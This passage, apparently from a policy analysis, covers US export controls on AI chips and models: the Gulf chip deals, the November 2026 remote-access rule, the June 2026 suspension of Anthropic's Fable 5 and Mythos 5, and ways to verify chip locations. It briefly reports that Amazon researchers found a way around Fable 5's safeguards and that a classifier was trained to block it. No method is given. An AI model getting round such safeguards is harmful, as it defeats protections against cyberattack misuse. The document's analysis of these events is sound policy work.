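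Deliveries depended on further approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. *US approves semiconductor sales to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Aliyeva, 2025) puts the limit at the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but the official wording it quotes leaves unclear whether that limit applies to each company or to both together.

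The Emirates got much more in July 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the country out of two groups subject to tighter controls, one concerned with chemical and biological weapons and the other with missiles. It moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Three sets of buyers could now import advanced AI chips into the Emirates without a licence:

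- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else still needed a licence, although the bureau said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

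The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. This lets Washington obtain concessions in stages, since it can see what the two companies do before it renews. The companies get a weak assurance, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and their access is guaranteed for only nine months.

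Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications also go to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can object. Approval is quicker when fewer officials can say no, but a threat to refuse is less convincing.

As for what the United States got in return, the bureau said in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the Emirates had reaffirmed their commitment to matching investments, and it praised their efforts to prevent diversion and their support for US military operations. In the rule, the bureau credits the Emirates with a working system of export controls, and notes that an American export control officer is stationed there and that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion.

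These returns are substantial, and the work on diversion is a real security safeguard. But the published rule sets no conditions on how G42, the Emirati government or any of the eight American companies test their models, report incidents or monitor use. The package also removed restrictions on American support for the Emirates' drone programmes. A government that wanted a promise of human control over AI weapons might have asked for one then, but the rule contains none.

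### The withdrawn draft of 2026

Commerce officials considered turning the Gulf approach into a general rule. In March 2026 the Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis described a draft in which the demands grew with the size of the installation:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** a buyer could still need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
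- **Up to 100,000 chips:** the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- **Up to 200,000 chips:** US export control officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more:** the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Unlike the Biden rule, the draft did not exempt close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the draft could help stop chips from being diverted to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the worldwide licence requirement was far too broad for those purposes, which suggested the administration wanted bargaining power over its allies. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and that it wanted to promote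 secure exports of American technology.

The top step supports Khan's suspicion. If a country could satisfy it with either investment or security guarantees, as the reported wording suggests, a large enough investment could have replaced a safeguard. An ally given that choice would reasonably conclude that the security risk was negotiable.

The software meant to prevent clustering is more relevant to safety. Training a leading model takes many chips working together, so a limit on linking them restricts what the buyer can develop as well as who can use the hardware. But the draft applied this limit only to the smallest installations, which are the least able to train a dangerous model. The draft's conditions for installations large enough for the limit to matter were assurances, visits and money.

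The department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March. An official said it had only ever been a draft. A former official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to reconcile American leadership in AI with national security. The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department's trade promotion arm launched three days later, was a separate initiative, as an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai points out.

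### The rule of November 2026

The administration adopted a general rule on 19 November 2026, shortly after announcing it on the eve of the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as evidence that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the terms may change.

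National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains the rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced computing power by renting it in another country, having chips diverted through another country, or designing their own chips and having them made abroad.

#### Renting computing power

The licence requirement for remote access begins when a foreign data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or the 22 arms-embargoed countries.

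To convert this threshold into chips, take the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, double it, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 manages about 989.5 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It takes 758 of them to pass 12 million (758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656), which is about 95 standard servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000 TPP each, 334 are enough. (The 570 chips mentioned earlier assumed a TPP of 21,000 each.)

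That is a small installation by the standards of leading AI developers. If each has the TPP of a B200, the 35,000 Blackwell chips authorised for the Gulf in 2025 have a combined TPP of about 1.26 billion, more than 100 times the threshold. The threshold is less than half the yearly allowance for small orders in the Biden rule, although that allowance covered what a customer bought, while the new threshold covers what Chinese and similar companies can use.

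Data centres cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one site in Malaysia and 300 at another, and the operator runs the two as a single pool. Each site is below the limit, but together they provide about 12.7 million TPP, so a licence is required. The same applies if a customer from elsewhere uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

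The exporter is responsible for finding this out and must obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. A foreign operator that withholds information may therefore lose its supplier without American officials having to prove wrongdoing.

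The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre starts selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies a year after it installs its chips, the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt. Operators that were already selling such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions.

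Under the rule, officials will decide case by case whether a Chinese company can rent chips. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company wants to import the most powerful chips, and it lets Washington offer approvals in negotiations. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

There is one exemption based on what the AI does. No licence is needed if a Chinese company uses the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The bureau reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. It is therefore willing to base licence terms on a model's function, and could in principle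 also base them on the model's capabilities or how its developer has tested it.

#### Applying the rule to the past

The bureau also claims some of this was already illegal. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now says this phrase always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

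Many companies had understood the law differently, with some reason, because the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers over cloud computing, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has authority for every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

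If the claims hold, data centre operators with Chinese customers could be penalised for past business, which gives Washington more leverage over them. But an operator accused after following the published advice has learned that the United States can withdraw permission retroactively, and a foreign government weighing an American offer will notice this too.

#### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for, unless the recipient is an American company. The four Southeast Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips, apparently in large part to serve Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

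US officials will judge each application on its effect on US security and foreign policy and on the importing country's conduct. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that they will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on enforcement. A Malaysian company with an excellent record may therefore have trouble getting chips if its government is lax, which gives the company a reason to lobby for the controls that Washington wants.

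The rule also has penalties for governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring licences for more of their chips or lowering their status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies or individuals on the Entity List, a blacklist for US exports, or temporarily bar them from receiving American goods. Import restrictions could put pressure even on a country that can do without Nvidia's chips, because it might still need to sell its own products to Americans.

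None of the five governments had to sign these demands. Compared with the Gulf deals, this saves negotiating time and lets Washington set the terms alone. But the five have promised nothing in return for access, and they have no stated quantity of chips to expect if they cooperate.

If the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, the exporter needs no licence but must file monthly reports. These list the parties, their ultimate parents, the end users, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Local companies that want their own chips must wait for a licence, while Microsoft or Amazon can build data centres in the same country without one. The exemption may reduce diversion, since the US government can supervise American companies more easily. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage and leaves more of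 these countries' computing power under American control.

#### What changed for the Emirates

Law firms describe the rule's effect on the Emirates differently. Holland & Knight says the rule creates a new licence requirement with an exception for preapproved buyers. A&O Shearman says it requires a licence only where the July rule would already have required one, and that officials will presume approval.

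The two accounts are compatible. US regulations divide advanced AI chips into a more powerful class and a less powerful one. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* notes that July's regulatory text dealt only with the less powerful chips. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau said it would keep enforcing an existing worldwide requirement for the more powerful ones. But that requirement came from the Biden rule, and the bureau abolished it in November. Since the Emirates had just joined the group of close allies, companies there without approval might have been free to import the more powerful chips. The new text closed that gap by naming the Emirates.

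In practice, the Emirates kept what it had bargained for. Approved buyers can still import without a licence, and others can expect to get one, whereas companies in the five newly controlled countries get only case-by-case review. But the Emirati approvals do not override controls on end use, so G42 would still need a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP.

#### Chips designed abroad

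The last part of the rule concerns chips that TSMC and other manufacturers make for foreign designers. A manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer comes from one of several groups of countries, including China and the five above. It also requires a licence, whatever the destination, for controlled chips from a designer that the bureau has neither approved nor authorised. Only designers based in Taiwan or in certain groups of allied and partner countries can be authorised. Israel is in none of these groups, so Israeli designers of advanced chips need specific approval or face immediate disruption. The Israeli government, unlike the Emirati one, had no deal with Washington on this.

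### What the terms secured

The table sorts the published terms by what they protect or obtain.

| Case | Diversion and security | Ownership and ties to China | Investment in the US | Safety of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, 2024 (agreed) | Secure development and use of AI | Removing Huawei equipment; giving up Chinese investments | None | "Responsible" development, in general terms |
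| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Security requirements; reporting; limits on where operators put chips; agreements on export controls and technology security | None | None | None |
| Gulf deals, 2025–26 (agreed) | Preventing diversion; Saudi government assurances; security and reporting duties | G42 and Core42 to become American or reapply | Emirati and Saudi investment | None |
| Draft rule, 2026 (withdrawn) | Monitoring by exporters; software against clustering; government assurances; visits by US officials | None | Investment in data centres, or security guarantees | None |
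| November 2026 rule (in force) | Customer checks; monthly reports; effective national export controls; cooperation on enforcement | Licences for large-scale supply to Chinese companies | None | None |

By this count, 16 of the 23 terms concern diversion or security, 4 concern ownership or ties to China, and 2 concern investment. Only one, the promise of responsible development in the Microsoft deal, comes close to addressing model safety. Another reader might classify the terms differently, and agreements between governments may contain unpublished clauses, though it would take many such clauses to change the overall pattern.

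Heim and O'Keefe wanted chip deals to secure more than the current conditions do. American law now requires the customer checks they proposed, and the cybersecurity requirements for data centres give model weights some of the protection they wanted. They also proposed incident reporting and a safety institute, but neither appears in the published conditions for any of the chips.

One reason is that the bureau can count chips and trace owners, while nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model is safe. Another is that these administrations mainly wanted to stay ahead of China and, from 2025, to attract investment. It may also matter who receives the chips. All eight American companies on the Emirati list are exempt from the licence requirement for the five new countries if their suppliers file reports, and they include several of the world's leading AI developers. A safety condition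 on their foreign data centres would regulate American companies through export law, which would be much harder to propose in Washington than requiring the removal of some Huawei equipment in Abu Dhabi.

The existing licence terms could still help with safety later, because the monthly reports and customer checks collect some information about where the chips are and who is using them. An agreement to limit or inspect very large training runs would depend on that information, which only the US government now receives. The checks cover whether a customer has Chinese owners, and an operator can pass them without knowing anything about what that customer is training.

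## Export controls on AI models

Once an exporter has shipped a chip, only the buyer can use it, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. A government can't recall a copy that has gone abroad. But most customers of the leading American developers have only hosted access, which means they send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls, and the developer can cut them off at once.

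Export law also covers technical knowledge, such as how to train or repair a model. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.

| Object of control | How fast denial works | Can the government reverse it? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | At once, but only if no copy has left | It can permit an export later, but can't undo one | Published weights of other models |
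| Hosted access | Within hours | Yes, within about a day | Other providers, older models, published weights |
| Technical knowledge | Slowly, because people keep what they know | Partly, since some staff may have left | Published research, hiring, imitating a model from its answers |

Hosted access is the most useful of these for bargaining because a government can let a developer offer it, block it, and then allow it again. That also makes it risky for buyers to depend on. Export law fits model weights better than hosted access, but Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controlling weights does not affect people who only use a hosted model. Such controls mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, who may include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

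### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security created a classification for model weights, 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the bureau thought no existing model had reached that threshold but expected some to do so soon.

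Exporting these weights anywhere required a licence unless an exception applied. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would by default approve licences for the 18 favoured allies and partners and refuse them for other countries. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced American chips. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in India would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Brazil, and officials would by default have refused it.

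The control exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest model with published weights. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that level would have been exempt. This made sense because there is little point in withholding a model when people can download one trained with more computing power. But a Chinese developer could also have freed many American models from US control by publishing the weights of a large model.

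The bureau shelved the Diffusion Rule just before the compliance date, so exporters never had to comply. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and its claim over foreign-trained weights. Chip licences still give weights some protection. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that under the January 2026 rule on chips for China, cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

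### The shutdown of June 2026

President Trump issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), the order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

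On 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

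The two sides disagreed about whether the directive was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the weakness was grave and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and said the company had received only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic later said that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do everything described in the Amazon report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk.

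On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lifting the controls did not give foreign customers access to Mythos 5, the more powerful version. It was at first available again only to US organisations, and in late July it was still limited to approved American institutions.

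### A control exchanged for safeguards

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed licences, and named what it had agreed to do. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the company agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity.

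According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

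Within 18 days the government obtained testing before release, reporting of misuse and a specific technical fix, while the published terms of the chip deals contain nothing comparable.

Anthropic was in a much weaker position than a state would have been. Without an agreement, it had to keep its newest models off the market because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. It operates under US law, so no other government could give it permission. A state can look for another supplier, retaliate, or wait for a new administration.

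Some of the concessions may also have been easy for the company to make. It had worked with the US government on testing for nearly two years. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block models that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous. The commitments it published have no deadlines or penalties. The main pressure to keep them is the possibility of another letter, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

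Foreign governments were not parties to this exchange. Their citizens lost access, but the US government asked nothing of the governments themselves, and only the developer could repair Fable 5. None of the June letters tied access to something a foreign state could do, such as reporting AI incidents or preventing misuse by its own companies. The US government would have to set such a condition to obtain safeguards from a state by controlling models.

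The procedure was also fast because it needed few people's agreement. Kessler said that letters of this kind do not need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that members of Congress from both parties asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment. Developers can't meet conditions in advance if they don't know what they are. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the bureau could instead publish the technical characteristics that concern it, using a temporary classification already available in the regulations.

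### Is using a model an export?

The classification for model weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, but it would not have stopped people from sending requests to Fable 5. The Commerce Department instead cited the emerging-technologies provision of the 2018 export control act and a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence, but no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

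A more basic problem is that using a hosted model may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who uses a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export.

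The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access does transfer some of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that US law lets companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. The possibility of laboriously extracting the source code does not make that transfer a deemed export, so the possibility of distillation may not make access to a model one either.

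Rozenshtein also considers the theory that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to make or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters could not be trusted, which was what the two sides disputed.

No court settled the question. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. In its complaint, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said it had lost its main development tool "instantaneously". It dropped the case after the controls ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

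The doubtful legal basis did little to weaken the government's bargaining position, because Anthropic had to comply within hours and a lawsuit takes much longer. The doubt matters more for a lasting arrangement with another state, which would not want to make valuable concessions under a licensing system that a court might strike down.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted similar restrictions without a formal order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners it had identified to officials. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold quotes OpenAI as saying that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

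The Anthropic letter two weeks earlier may have made OpenAI more willing to agree to the limited release. Many targets of economic sanctions also give way before anyone imposes them. But OpenAI presented the release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the voluntary framework, so it might have agreed anyway.

In July 2026, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews) reported, citing CNBC's sources, that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use new models. The White House denied that it approved releases. By September, companies were eager to join a "trusted partner" programme for early access, but *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* (The Information) reported that outsiders were unsure how it worked. The programme had no published standard that foreign companies could meet to qualify.

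### How other governments reacted

The shutdown came days before leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, wealthy democracies, met in France. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the United States' recognition that advanced models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and asked for access. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), he led talks on supplying the models through trusted partners. Silicon Canals reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also argued that democracies should have dependable access.

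The European Commission said that security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners. The European Union was about to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*), but it had not received an exemption.

France also looked for alternatives. Newsday (2026) reported that Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. The Commission had announced plans to support European AI earlier that month.

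Press reports of the summit do not mention any leader asking for American models to be hosted locally. Local hosting would have helped only if a European operator held the weights and could run the model independently. Otherwise, Anthropic could switch off a model in a Paris data centre as easily as one in Virginia, and the June control depended on the user's nationality wherever the model was hosted. Giving the weights to a European operator would solve that problem for Europe, but the United States could never take them back.

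Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1. That left one fewer independent organisation looking for dangerous flaws.

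In October the White House yielded and allowed AI models to be shared with Britain for testing. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian report based on The Telegraph, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It mentions no concession in return. Britain had something useful to offer, since the institute's testers can find problems that American developers would want to fix. But its access had depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the White House had been able to interrupt it with a request.

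### What a guarantee of access would be worth

A developer cannot guarantee access to its models by itself, because its government can order it to stop providing them. A useful guarantee would also have to bind the US government. Foreign governments sought assurances in June, but none of these became a published commitment binding both.

In the earlier bargaining model, the buyer valued access at 100 and its best alternative at 70, and it lost 20 by adopting the safeguard. It could accept up to a one-in-three chance of being cut off if it could then return to its alternative without further loss.

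Suppose instead that the buyer loses another 30 if it is cut off abruptly, because it has built its hospitals' or banks' software around the model and must rebuild in a hurry. If q is the chance of a cut-off, the buyer accepts only if 100(1 − q) + 40q − 20 ≥ 70. So q can be at most one in six, which is half the risk the buyer would tolerate if it didn't depend on the model.

A promise of several months' notice would reduce that extra cost without requiring the United States to rule out withdrawing a model. Such a promise would be hard to make for a newly discovered danger, when the purpose of the control is to act quickly, but easier for older models. In June Anthropic's customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, so a guarantee covering only the previous generation would still have had some value.

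### Open-weight models

Customers who want to avoid a cut-off can use an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. The strongest such models come mainly from China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can disable a copy already running on a customer's computers, although the developer could stop publishing new versions.

These models are several months behind the leading ones. National Law Review cites evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. In July the centre judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, though a single leaderboard does not measure overall ability.

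If the lag stays at six to eight months, denying a country access to hosted models delays its general AI capability by about that long. The delay may be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders could use the time to repair their systems. It is less useful for extracting a lasting concession from a state, because the state can refuse and expect an equivalent model to become available within a year. Companies that compete on having the newest model would be harmed more by waiting, as Legion claimed it was.

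Many users have already turned to Chinese models, which handled about 61 percent of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Governments use them too. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base. France's Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently place near the frontier, and its current flagship, an open-weight model, is strong but not leading.

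Once a customer downloads a model, the original developer can't monitor how people use the copy, block a dangerous request or install a better classifier after someone finds a weakness. If Washington's controls push customers towards open weights, it loses the means it used to get Fable 5 repaired. The customers still need chips to run the models they download, and for most of them those chips come from Nvidia.

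## Checking that export conditions are kept

A safeguard benefits the seller only if the buyer keeps to it. In the earlier example, a buyer that takes the chips but ignores the safeguard saves 20 and reduces the seller's gain from 40 to 10.

Suppose the seller detects a broken promise with probability p and then cuts the buyer off. Keeping the promise is worth 80 to the buyer, and breaking it is worth 100(1 − p) + pA, where A is the value of the buyer's outside option. When A is 40, the buyer does better by complying if p is at least one in three. When A is 70, p must be at least two in three. When A is 90, even certain detection doesn't make complying worthwhile, because a buyer who is cut off still gets 90. The seller therefore needs to watch a buyer with good alternatives more closely, as well as offer it better terms.

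### The scale of diversion

The chip controls focus on sales and do little by themselves to establish where a chip goes afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a hardware check, describes prosecutions in which investigators pieced together the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later. One Los Angeles case, charged in August 2025, concerns exports that allegedly began in October 2022.

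The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and counts chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Its 90 percent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations have already documented nearly 300,000, which is roughly the bottom of the range.

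Customs data offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

If the US government doesn't know whether tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of chips were diverted last year, it will struggle to tell whether a partner's new controls have helped.

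The Bureau of Industry and Security has limited means of checking whether export conditions are kept. Avellar writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a small budget and outdated technology were hampering its enforcement in July 2026. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau's work on all controlled goods in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar expects a shortfall even if Congress agrees. Prosecutors have had some success, charging 17 people in six investigations under the current administration, according to a government count reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

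### Visits, records and customer checks

| Method | What it shows | Who runs it | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use visit | Whether chips are on site that day | Officials, exporters or auditors | High for each site | Later changes, remote users |
| Chip registry (proposed) | Who should have each chip, and where | The bureau, chip designers or a third party | Continuous record-keeping | Transfers that nobody reports |
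| Customer checks | Who owns the customer and what business it is in | Exporters and data centres | Staff time and database fees | What the customer does with the chips |
| Exporter reports | What the exporter shipped, when and to whom | Exporters | Low for the government | Events after delivery |
| Location verification | Roughly where a working chip is | Chip designers or a third party | Low for the software, more for a full system | Chips in transit or storage, remote users |
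| Hardware records of use (proposed) | What kind of computing a chip did | Undecided | Unknown | Whether the resulting model is safe |

Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

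US officials also need the host government's cooperation, which they had in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over possible diversion and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company together and interviewed its chief executive. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

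As of mid-November 2026, the American authorities had announced no charges in the Megaspeed case, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. Singapore's police, who are investigating suspected false declarations, found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offences, but are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Senator Maria Cantwell, quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, accuses the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings.

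One question in the investigation is whether Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips over a network. Counting the servers in a building, or even proving that every chip was in the right place, would not have answered this, because an inspector can't tell from the racks who is renting the servers.

A visit is also of little use unless the inspector knows which chips should be there. In September 2026 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposed in *Tracking AI Chips* that a single body should be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. The monthly reports that exporters must now file are a start, but National Law Review's list of their contents does not include serial numbers, so the reports would not let officials follow an individual chip.

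*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg recently found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer it did not name. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose who is buying its chips. Washington now judges Malaysia partly on how well it prevents diversion, yet the Malaysian government apparently lacks a complete list of the buyers it is supposed to watch.

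Customer checks can prevent some bad sales. Exporters can use specialised software to search company filings for hidden links to blacklisted firms, and can compare a customer's declared purpose with its usual business. Avellar points out that this screening cannot monitor a customer after the sale. The November 2026 rule therefore also relies on data centres to check their own customers. Nvidia has warned neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Outsiders cannot easily confirm a neocloud's share of Chinese clients without its own records.

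### Location verification

A server at a known place can check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a signal. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is at most 150t kilometres from the server.

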